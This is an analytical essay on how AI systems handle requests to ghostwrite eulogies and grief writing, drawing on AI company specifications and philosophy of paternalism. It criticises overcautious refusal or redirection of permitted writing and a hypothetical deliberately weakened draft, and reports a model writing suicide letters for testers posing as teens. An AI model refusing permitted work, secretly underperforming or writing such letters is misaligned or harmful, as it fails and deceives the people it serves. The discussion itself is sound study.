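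The daughter's case may be similar, depending on what the assistant knows about her. If she told it in the spring that she wanted to speak about her mother in her own words when the time came, a reminder would be fair. Usually the assistant will have no such record, and under the guideline it should then assume that her long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume a "weak preference" for self-actualization (fulfilling one's potential), kindness and truth.

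These assumptions could justify one line suggesting that she write the opening herself, but not much more. OpenAI describes the second set as subtle defaults that must never override instructions. It also tells the assistant to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and an average person who has a funeral on Thursday wants a speech.

OpenAI is firmer about refusals. It says the assistant should never refuse a request unless a rule or a higher-ranking instruction requires it, so ChatGPT may not withhold the eulogy on the grounds that writing it herself would do her good. A root-level rule also forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of morality. That rule is aimed at whistleblowing and vigilantism, but it also supports the earlier argument that an assistant has no authority to enforce Jamie's duty to Kia.

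A company that builds on OpenAI's models can still make an assistant that won't write drafts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells an AI math tutor for ninth graders to give hints instead of answers. A student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The preferred reply keeps giving hints, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. A grief-journaling app could likewise tell its assistant to ask questions and never write the letter. OpenAI expects that developers who restrict users too much will lose customers.

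The daughter could open such an app without knowing about the restriction. The Model Spec partly covers this, since the assistant must not apply a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked them as confidential. The app's assistant should tell her early that it doesn't write drafts, so that she has time to go elsewhere.

### A father's death

In one example, a grieving user doesn't ask for any writing. Their father died last year, they are still having a hard time, and they feel that their friends are tired of hearing about it. The preferred reply offers condolences, says grief often lasts longer than people expect, and suggests a support group or a therapist. It adds that keeping a journal, making a photo album or planting a tree might be "a powerful way to stay connected to him" and to work through feelings. It ends by offering to listen.

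The reply labeled a violation also recommends therapy and journaling, but it tells the user to either keep dwelling on the death or move forward, so OpenAI is judging the replies more on sympathy than on advice. Trials of private writing have found little or no benefit for ordinary grief, so "Some people find it helps to write" would be more accurate than calling it "powerful." Suggesting a therapist has better support if the user's grief is still severe after a year, because guided programs for prolonged grief work for many people.

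This user wants company and has no deadline. If the assistant gave the daughter the same reply, it would be offering something she hasn't asked for.

"Respect real-world ties," a root-level section, is also mostly about people who want company. OpenAI forbids the assistant from forming any relationship with users that weakens their ability or desire to connect with other people. The examples deal with loneliness, friendship and romance, and none involves ghostwriting. But the section also says the assistant should help people manage by themselves and not make decisions for them. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the preferred reply asks when things started to feel different and leaves the decision to the user. Choosing what a eulogy is about is a smaller decision of the same kind.

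The table shows how each example or rule might shape the assistant's first reply to the daughter.

| Part of the Model Spec | Likely first reply to the daughter |
|---|---|
| Valentine's card | Asks about her mother before drafting |
| Default of attempting the request | Drafts something and says which details would improve it |
| Resignation letter | Pauses if she has said before that she wants to write it herself |
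| Father's death | Offers sympathy and mentions writing as one way to remember |
| "Respect real-world ties" | Suggests asking her brother or aunt for stories |

The first three rows all come from guidelines, so the levels of authority don't settle whether to ask first or draft first. The rule about real-world ties ranks highest, but an assistant can easily follow it alongside any of the others, for example by writing the whole speech and still suggesting that she call her aunt.

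### Keeping the words true

OpenAI's rules on accuracy may affect the eulogy more than its rules on wellbeing do. Under the accuracy rules, the assistant should leave out any inessential detail it is unsure of. OpenAI makes an exception for creative writing and other cases where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth. Mourners will take the facts in a eulogy literally, even though it can look like creative writing because it has a style and an audience. The assistant should therefore treat it as factual writing and leave a gap if it doesn't know what the mother did on Sundays.

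Another rule helps preserve the daughter's voice. When someone asks for a change to a text, such as a translation or new formatting, the assistant shouldn't alter anything else. If she asks it to fix the spelling on a page she wrote, it should leave "she got so mad if you thanked her" as it is. Her request would need to be that specific, because if she only asked it to "make this better", the rule wouldn't stop it from making her sound friendlier, as models did in Röttger and colleagues' study.

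OpenAI is more permissive about deceiving recipients. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead third parties, but a user can explicitly override this. If Kia asks whether Jamie wrote the apology, the assistant shouldn't offer a false yes unprompted, but the rule alone wouldn't stop it from drafting one if Jamie told it to. OpenAI notes separately that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies. A firmer default would be better here, because the answer matters to Kia.

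### The test of reflection

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has no ladder of defaults for this kind of request. Anthropic asks Claude to consider five things about the person it is helping:

- *Immediate desires* are what the person wants from this exchange, taken neither too literally nor too loosely. The daughter wants a speech, so an essay on grief would be no use to her.
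- *Final goals* are the reasons behind the request. She presumably wants to get through Thursday and do right by her mother.
- *Background desiderata* are standards that a good answer should meet even though nobody has stated them. Her speech shouldn't last twenty minutes or embarrass her father.
- *Autonomy* is her right to make decisions about her own life.
- *Wellbeing* includes how her life goes in the long run as well as what she wants now.

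Defenders of complying would emphasize her immediate desires and autonomy, and defenders of redirecting would emphasize her wellbeing. Defenders of collaborating can appeal to her final goals, since a generic speech wouldn't do right by her mother. Claude has to consider all of these, but the list doesn't specify how much weight each one gets.

Anthropic's test is more specific: relying on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to program, so Claude can just write it. That changes if the person has said they want to get better at coding, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them.

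The test works well at the extremes. A death notice passes easily. A man who says he wants to write to his dead father every night, and then asks Claude for thirty finished letters, probably wouldn't endorse that request if he thought about it. The users in Anthropic's study who sent a partner Claude's words and later said "it wasn't me" reflected only after sending the messages.

For the eulogy, the answer depends on when the daughter reflects. On Wednesday night she may approve of anything that lets her sleep. A year later she could be grateful for the draft or wish she had tried to write her own. Jebar King stayed happy with his grandmother's obituary, but someone else might not have.

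How she feels about having accepted a draft also depends on what she believes and what she compares it with. If she believes that mourners who don't write fail to heal, she may reproach herself, although the trials give her no reason to. She may regret the draft more if she compares it with the speech she might have written in a free week than if she compares it with having nothing prepared on Thursday. Anthropic doesn't specify which comparison she should make.

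Claude has to guess at all this from one sentence. It could reasonably ask whether she would like to write any of the speech herself, but she can only tell it what she thinks on Tuesday. The test also concerns whether she may rely on Claude, not how Claude should help. She might endorse both an instant draft and a draft that follows two questions, so Claude still has to choose between them.

Anthropic is clearer that when Claude gives less than its full help, it should say so and not pass off a weaker result as its best. So Claude shouldn't write the daughter a deliberately flat speech in the hope that she will rewrite it. A short draft with a gap is honest if Claude calls it a plain start and offers a full version.

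Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* also mentions policies for managing risks in "sensitive human-AI interactions," but that description is too general for an assistant to use in deciding how to answer her.

### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI redirects teenagers more readily than adults. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. When they want a quick answer, it can guide them through the steps instead. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder points them to Study Mode, which teaches through questions.

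This makes sense for homework. A teacher needs an essay on *Macbeth* only as a sign that the student has learned something, so nearly all of its value is in writing it. But a 16-year-old who has to speak at a grandmother's funeral needs the speech itself. An assistant could easily mistake "a five-minute speech for Thursday" for a school assignment, so the teenager should be able to correct it in a few words.

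OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first and encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of support. For the grandchild, this could mean helping with the speech and suggesting that a parent or an uncle hear it before Thursday. The commitment is also a reason not to send a bereaved teenager off alone to write about their deepest feelings. In the Gaza trial, adolescents' depression rose for a while after such writing.

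An assistant should refuse to write a suicide letter, for reasons unrelated to process value. Fortune (2026) describes tests from the previous year in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and found that ChatGPT would write a suicide letter to the teenager's parents if asked. When a person talks about suicide, the Model Spec instead calls for the assistant to acknowledge what the person feels and point them to a crisis line or someone they trust.

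Letters to the dead can raise the same concern less obviously. If a daughter wants her letter to end with "I'll see you soon, Mom," she may believe in heaven, or she may be thinking of ending her life. An assistant that is unsure should ask her directly and kindly before continuing the letter.

### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* by testing six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. One of the six, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

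GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%. These are decent scores on everyday requests, but GPT-5 Thinking, which came first, also graded the test, and models can favor replies that resemble their own. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. OpenAI has since released newer models.

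The 225 clauses share 596 conversations, an average of fewer than three each, so a model could fail every conversation about asking for details and lose less than a percentage point overall. Traits such as tact are also harder to grade than safety limits, and *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec contains both. Whether a model was gentle enough with a mourner, for example, is partly a matter of taste.

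Guo and Wolfe print one conversation as an illustration, which happens to involve personal writing. A user is working on a romantic haiku for a partner and asks for three to choose from. The developer has told the model to answer everything with a single haiku, so the model passes if it writes one haiku and nothing else. The conversation tests whether the model obeys the developer, so a model could pass without showing any interest in the partner.

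HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, is more relevant to the disagreement over eulogies. It scores assistants on six habits meant to keep people in charge of their own lives, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Language models write the test requests and grade the replies. The researchers found that support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between companies and between habits. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at not trying to manipulate the user's values.

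A higher score on such a test wouldn't always mean a better reply to the daughter. An assistant that encourages learning whenever it can would treat her request as a chance to improve her writing. One that always asks a clarifying question would score well for asking but still tire her. Neither HumanAgencyBench nor OpenAI's test reports separate results for eulogies or personal letters.

OpenAI's release notes give some idea of what the company thinks its customers want. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted one model to use fewer teaser-like phrases, including "If you want…", and advertised another as delivering what people ask for "with less back and forth." Many people understandably find these phrases tiresome. But an assistant might use one to invite the daughter to contribute, as in "If you want, tell me something she always said," and a model trained to avoid them may be less likely to do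 so. The notes are about general use and don't show how ChatGPT responds to mourners.

The published accounts from mourners are older and few. Tori McCun got questions from ChatGPT, but only because she told it to ask them.

Anyone with access to the main assistants could collect better evidence in an afternoon by sending each one the daughter's request a hundred times, in fresh conversations, and counting how often the first reply contains a full speech, a question or an invented fact. They could then add "just write it" or a sentence about the scarf to the request and see whether the replies change. This would show whether assistants do what their makers intend, but not whether the daughter is better off.

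## When steering becomes paternalism, and when to ask

Asking the daughter a question before drafting and refusing to draft at all both steer her toward writing the eulogy herself, but few people would find them equally objectionable. Definitions of paternalism help explain why. Whether the assistant should draft first or ask first depends on how likely she is to want to write the speech herself and how bad a wrong guess would be for her. The definitions don't settle that choice, because the assistant can do either respectfully.

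### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically toward another, by doing something or by omitting to do it, if three conditions hold:

- The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person hasn't consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for that person.

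Dworkin finds the first condition, interference, the hardest to pin down. Lying to people or imposing requirements on them is clearly interference. But suppose a father thinks one of his children is hopeless with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling and tells the sibling to spend it in that child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it isn't obvious that the father has interfered with anything.

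The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. *Soft* paternalism interferes only when a choice may not be informed and voluntary, for instance by stopping someone at Mill's unsafe bridge long enough to find out whether they know about the danger. *Hard* paternalism overrides even informed and voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind.

Few choices are perfectly voluntary. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that pressure, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and emotional states unsuited to clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. A choice only has to be "voluntary enough," and the standard rises with the size and permanence of the harm it risks. A daughter whose mother died two days ago may well not be thinking clearly. But a draft she can throw away risks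 very little, so her request for one easily meets the standard. If she wanted to sell her mother's house that afternoon, a friend would have more reason to slow her down.

Soft paternalism allows the assistant to correct a user's mistake. If she seems to think it knows things about her mother, it should tell her that it doesn't and would be guessing.

Feinberg's view also limits what an assistant may do to prevent regret. Suppose young smokers know that older people usually wish they had never started, and choose to smoke anyway. On his view, their future regret doesn't entitle anyone to stop them now. Similarly, even a reliable forecast that the daughter will one day wish she had written the speech herself wouldn't justify withholding a draft when she asks for one.

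Arneson thinks this is too strict. A seat-belt law and a state that dictates every detail of a person's religious life are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law takes away far less of people's control over their lives. Arneson thinks interfering can be right when the interference is slight and the benefit enormous. A defender of redirecting could use this argument, but would need to show an enormous benefit. The trials of private writing found little or no benefit for ordinary grief.

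### Five replies to the daughter

Giving the daughter a draft and inviting her to change it isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because she gets what she asked for and loses nothing by being invited. Dworkin says a warning label on a cigarette packet isn't paternalistic either, since it is meant for smokers' own good but doesn't interfere with their liberty.

When an assistant asks the daughter a question before drafting, it matters why it asks and whether she can skip the question. "What would she say when someone thanked her?" makes for a better speech, so it isn't only for the daughter's own good. "Would you like to write this yourself?" may be, and if she has to answer before she gets a draft, the assistant has imposed a requirement. The legal scholar Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, argues that making people choose is paternalistic when they would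 rather not. They may be too busy, find the decision painful, or not want to be responsible for it, all of which could be true of the daughter. Sunstein recommends "simplified active choosing," which means asking people but letting them rely on a default. An assistant could do this by ending its question with "or I can just write it."

A suggestion that the user try writing is harder to classify. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, holds that paternalists replace another person's judgment with their own. Giving someone reasons usually avoids this, because the person still decides how much weight to give them. But Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of the other person's judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. *Rational Persuasion,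 Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On either account, an assistant may suggest once that the user write the opening. If the user says "Just write it" and the assistant still explains the benefits of writing, both objections apply.

Suppose the assistant gives the daughter a deliberately flat speech, presents it as its usual work, and counts on her being disappointed enough to rewrite it. This meets all three of Dworkin's conditions. It is also deception, even if every sentence in the reply is true. Dworkin mentions a husband who replaces his sleeping pills with cough medicine so that his wife can't harm herself. He deceives her without saying a word. But the swap may save her life, while the weak draft doesn't protect the daughter from any harm.

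A placebo is a more charitable comparison. The doctor misleads the patient, but has good reason to think the patient will benefit. An assistant has no such reason to think that a deliberately bad draft will help a mourner. She might also assume that nothing better is available and read the flat speech on Thursday.

Refusal is less deceptive than the weak draft, since she at least knows to look elsewhere, but it is still paternalistic if the only reason for it is her own good. An assistant that writes her emails and birthday toasts but makes her write this speech herself, because it would be good for her, is imposing a requirement on her. That is true even if, as a defender might argue by comparing the refusal to the father's will, she has no claim on the assistant's work. Cholbi's account gives the same result whether or not she was entitled to the help, because withholding something can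 also replace her judgment with someone else's. If her choice is voluntary enough, the refusal is hard paternalism. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes a rule against this, which describes withholding help because a person supposedly can't handle it as "disrespectful and usually mistaken."

Friends sometimes refuse favors for a person's own good. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, describes someone who ignores a sibling's request to stop at the liquor store. Tsai argues that closeness can make this acceptable, because intimates share a history, know each other well, and have made themselves vulnerable to each other. It might therefore be acceptable for the daughter's brother to say, "No, you should write it, you'll be sorry if you don't." An assistant may remember her past conversations, but the trust and vulnerability are only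 on her side. Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that closeness makes paternalism any less wrong. If they are right, her brother needs some other justification, and the assistant's case for refusing is no stronger than before.

### Whether a default can be neutral

The debate about nudges casts doubt on one possible defense of complying, that an instant draft avoids all this because the assistant simply does what it was told. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. In their best-known example, children in a school cafeteria take more of whatever food is easiest to see, so the manager influences their lunch however the dishes are arranged.

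*For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg, 2016) extends this to plain information. It retells the case of Mrs. Jones, a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident, who had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Her lawyer, William Simon, listed the advantages, then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that a deal "wouldn't be total justice," and she was ready to refuse it. Mrs. Jones took the deal after a colleague of his went over the same considerations in a different order, said slightly more about the remote chance of jail, and left out the remark about justice.

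So an assistant that offers the daughter a choice is still steering her. "I can write it, or help you write it" and "I can help you write it, or write it for you" offer the same options, but the order may affect which speech she ends up with. Defaults can have large effects. In one pension plan that Lichtenberg cites, the share of employees saving for retirement rose from 49% to 86% when the employer began enrolling people automatically.

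The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that designed influence, unlike unintended influence, "imposes the will of one agent on another." On this view, a developer that gives no thought to whether people write their own eulogies isn't steering anyone in the objectionable sense.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, answer that this excuse depends on ignorance. A cafeteria manager who can reliably predict what people will eat under every arrangement, including the existing one, controls the result even by leaving the trays alone. A novice who understands only one way to influence customers could choose not to use it, so they can fairly complain if he does.

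AI companies are somewhere between the two managers. They could measure how often people go on to write something of their own after getting a full draft, a short draft or a question, but nobody has published such figures for eulogies. They have reason to expect that people will keep most of a full draft, since participants in the study of political opinions rarely edited theirs. As the evidence improves, it gets harder to call the instant draft a neutral choice. But Ivanković and Moles point out that their argument doesn't favor any particular arrangement, so it doesn't support redirecting either.

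If every first reply steers her somewhat, the assistant can at least steer openly. Dworkin's entry cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default was just as effective when people learned that it had been chosen because defaults usually work. An invitation such as "Send me something she always said, and I'll build the speech around it" is open, because the daughter can see what it is for and can ignore it.

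### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can help compare the remaining replies. Let *p* be the chance that a person making this request would, on reflection, prefer to write the text themselves. The harm scores below are invented and represent, in arbitrary units, how much worse off a wrong first reply leaves the person.

- A plain draft costs 10 if the person would prefer to write, and nothing otherwise.
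- Withholding a draft costs 20 if the person would not prefer to write, and nothing otherwise.
- A question about which they would prefer always costs 2, for the trouble of answering.
- A draft with an invitation costs 4 if the person would prefer to write, because the invitation makes it easier to start, and nothing otherwise.

A reply's expected harm is the harm it would do if wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. If *p* is 0.3, withholding a draft has a 0.7 chance of being wrong, so its expected harm is 0.7 × 20, or 14.

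| First reply | Expected cost | At *p* = 0.3 | At *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 10*p* | 3 | 1 |
| No draft | 20(1 − *p*) | 14 | 18 |
| Question | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Draft with an invitation | 4*p* | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Let *p* be the probability that the person would rather write the piece themselves. Without the invitation, the assistant should draft when *p* is 0.1 and ask when it is 0.3, and the two options are equally good at 0.2. With the invitation, that reply is best whenever *p* is below 0.5. Asking is best between 0.5 and 0.9, and withholding a draft is best only above 0.9.

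Researchers apply the same reasoning to assistants that get ambiguous instructions. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a paper on robots, proves that asking is best only if the answer is expected to reduce the harm from mistakes by more than the burden of asking. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) estimates both before each reply. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test of ambiguous questions, where users could easily correct an answer, the assistant often estimated that asking first would gain nothing.

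That result supports offering a draft with an invitation, but another language model simulated the users, and their wishes were fixed from the start. A mourner's wishes may change when she sees a draft. She might have thought of the scarf on her own, then read a smooth paragraph about generosity and been satisfied with it. Correcting a draft is easy only if she still knows what she would have said.

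People seem to follow roughly the same logic, with a bias toward asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 120 people imagine requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets, or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask a question first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 20 points higher when there were two possibilities instead of one. A third possibility made no difference, and worse consequences for a mistake added only about 4 points. It's normal for a friend to ask "Which cabinet?" even though opening the wrong one does no harm. A woman who hasn't slept may find an equally unnecessary question harder to take.

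*Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014) favors asking people when they know the subject well and their situations differ, and using defaults when the subject is complex and unfamiliar. The daughter knows her mother but may never have written a eulogy, so an assistant could ask about her mother and choose the length and structure itself.

### What each view would change

People who favor complying would assign a lower *p* to someone with a funeral in two days. They might also say that 10 is too high for a draft she can delete, and that 2 is too low for a question on one of the worst days of her life. If the question counts as 5, asking is better than writing a plain draft only if *p* is above 0.5.

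Defenders of redirecting would raise *p*, or raise the penalty of 10 for a plain draft, because she can't give the speech again. Raising that penalty makes drafting look worse, but it doesn't make withholding look better than asking. Withholding is better than asking only if *p* is above 0.9 or the penalty for withholding is much smaller than 20. At *p* = 0.3, that penalty would have to be below about 2.9, which is hard to believe two days before a funeral.

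The penalty of 4 matters most for people who favor collaborating. If a fluent draft displaces a person's own thoughts even with an invitation, the true penalty may be closer to 10. At *p* = 0.3, a question becomes the better choice when the penalty is above about 6.7. The invitation also has to be short, because reading it takes a moment, which the model leaves out. If reading it added 1 to everyone's penalty, a draft with an invitation would score 2.2 at *p* = 0.3, slightly worse than a question, and 1.4 at *p* = 0.1, slightly worse than a plain draft.

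Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives a reason to doubt *p* itself. Psychologists have found that people often form their preferences when they have to choose, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. Hausman describes Mary, who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night and regrets it on Wednesday morning. She did prefer the mousse on Tuesday, so her Wednesday preference is not necessarily her real one. Likewise, there may be no fact about what the daughter "really" prefers until somebody asks her, and the wording of the question may affect her answer.

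Hausman's alternative is to rely on rules of thumb about what is usually good for people, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. One such rule is "Most eulogies are better with one true story in them." An assistant can follow it without guessing her hidden wishes, by leaving a gap for the story. On Feinberg's view, even if *p* were known exactly, it would only predict what she would want on reflection, and the right to decide belongs to her as she is when she makes the request. The model can therefore help an assistant choose among replies that leave her free to choose, but a high *p* can't justify a refusal.

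### What the model leaves out

The model includes only harm to the person asking. Suppose Jamie wants an apology to Kia and would never regret having it drafted, so *p* is zero. In the model, the plain draft then does no harm, even if Kia would be hurt to learn that an AI wrote it. Harm to Kia would be easy to add to the model, but the assistant would have to guess how much from Jamie's side of the story.

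It also assumes that a question gets a useful answer. Derner's analysis allows for mistakes that remain after the reply, but a flat cost of 2 does not. Suppose a share *u* of people can't say what they want, and the assistant then gives them a plain draft. At *p* = 0.3, the question costs 2 + 3*u*. If more than a third can't answer, asking is worse than drafting straight away. Two days after a death, a third seems plausible. For someone who types "i don't know, i can't think," a few plain sentences to react to would be kinder than a second question.

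### Six requests

For **the Thursday eulogy**, the assistant can introduce the short draft described earlier, which has a gap for one story, by saying, "I'm so sorry about your mother. Here's a plain start. If you send me something she always did or said, I'll build the rest around it, or I can write a full version now."

Someone who wants **a newspaper obituary** probably doesn't care much about writing it alone, so *p* is low, but the facts have to be right. The assistant can reply, "I'm sorry for your loss. I've drafted the obituary with blanks for the names, dates and service details, and left room for a line or two about what he was like." If the family wants a longer tribute, the assistant can treat it more like the eulogy.

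A letter to a dead brother has no deadline and no reader, so most of its value comes from writing it. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the loss from withholding a draft is only 5. Withholding then has an expected loss of 1.5, slightly less than the question's 2. But a half-point difference on an invented scale is a poor reason to override a request, and the assistant can get nearly all the benefit by asking: "I'm sorry about your brother. What would you want to tell him first, or would it help if I wrote something for you to change?"

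When a user asks for a note to a bereaved colleague, the assistant should provide a usable draft right away. It might reply, "You could send this: 'Dear Sam, I was so sorry to hear about your dad, and I'm thinking of you.' If you ever met him or remember a story Sam told about him, you could add that too." If the note is for a close friend, the assistant can reasonably ask for a memory like this before drafting, because the friend may expect more than a polite message.

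The partner has a stake in **wedding vows**, and there is usually time to talk. The assistant could say, "Congratulations! What is one thing you love about living with your partner, and one thing you want to promise? I can help you turn your answers into vows, or show you an example first." The one-line warning about how a partner may react can go under the draft, unless the couple are writing their vows with AI together.

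Somebody who asks for a diary entry about a loss may want a way to begin, or may be too tired to type much. An assistant could reply, "You could start with whatever you keep coming back to today, even if it's one line. If you'd rather, you can talk it through and I'll write it down, or I can show you an example." The assistant doesn't ask about their deepest feelings, because writing about those can leave people feeling worse for a while, and this person may be alone late at night.

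### Cues that change the reply

A user's stated wish to write the text herself matters more than any guess based on the type of text. If she says "I want to do this myself, but I'm stuck," *p* is close to 1, and a full speech would be the wrong answer even on Wednesday night. A first question or a comment on her opening line would help her more. If she stated that wish months ago and now asks for a draft, attaching a reminder of it to the draft isn't even *weak* paternalism. Dworkin uses that term for interfering with a person's means when they are likely to defeat the person's own ends.

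"Just write it" is an equally clear cue to draft the piece without steering. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models for people's long-term well-being, warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. A mourner who has to argue for a draft may end up resenting both the assistant and the idea of writing. A funeral in an hour is also a cue to write the draft, even if she doesn't say so.

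Some people ask for permission, as when a woman who needs a eulogy asks, "Is it bad if I don't write it myself?" Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users repeatedly asked Claude whether their lifestyle choices were okay, and it told them what they "should" and "must" do without turning to their own values. It would be better to tell the woman that many people have help with a eulogy, that families differ about it, and that she can decide how much of this one to write. If she is worried about how her brother will react, she can ask him.

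Other cues concern the person's state more than the text. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) treats vulnerability as situational, not as a fixed trait. An assistant shouldn't assume that everyone who mentions a death is fragile, but it should pay attention to what they write. Suppose a man asks for another letter to his wife and adds that he has hardly left the house in the two years since she died. The assistant can help with the letter and gently suggest a doctor or grief therapist, since he may have prolonged grief disorder.

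Signs of crisis, such as talk of wanting to die or a request for goodbye letters to several relatives, override the writing task. Stopping to ask about suicide and helping the person reach a crisis line can go against their request, but Feinberg's sliding standard supports it because despair makes a choice less voluntary and death is irreversible. Dworkin's entry gives a second justification. People know they are prone to depression, so they would plausibly agree in advance to let others step in briefly to find out whether they are ill and get them help.
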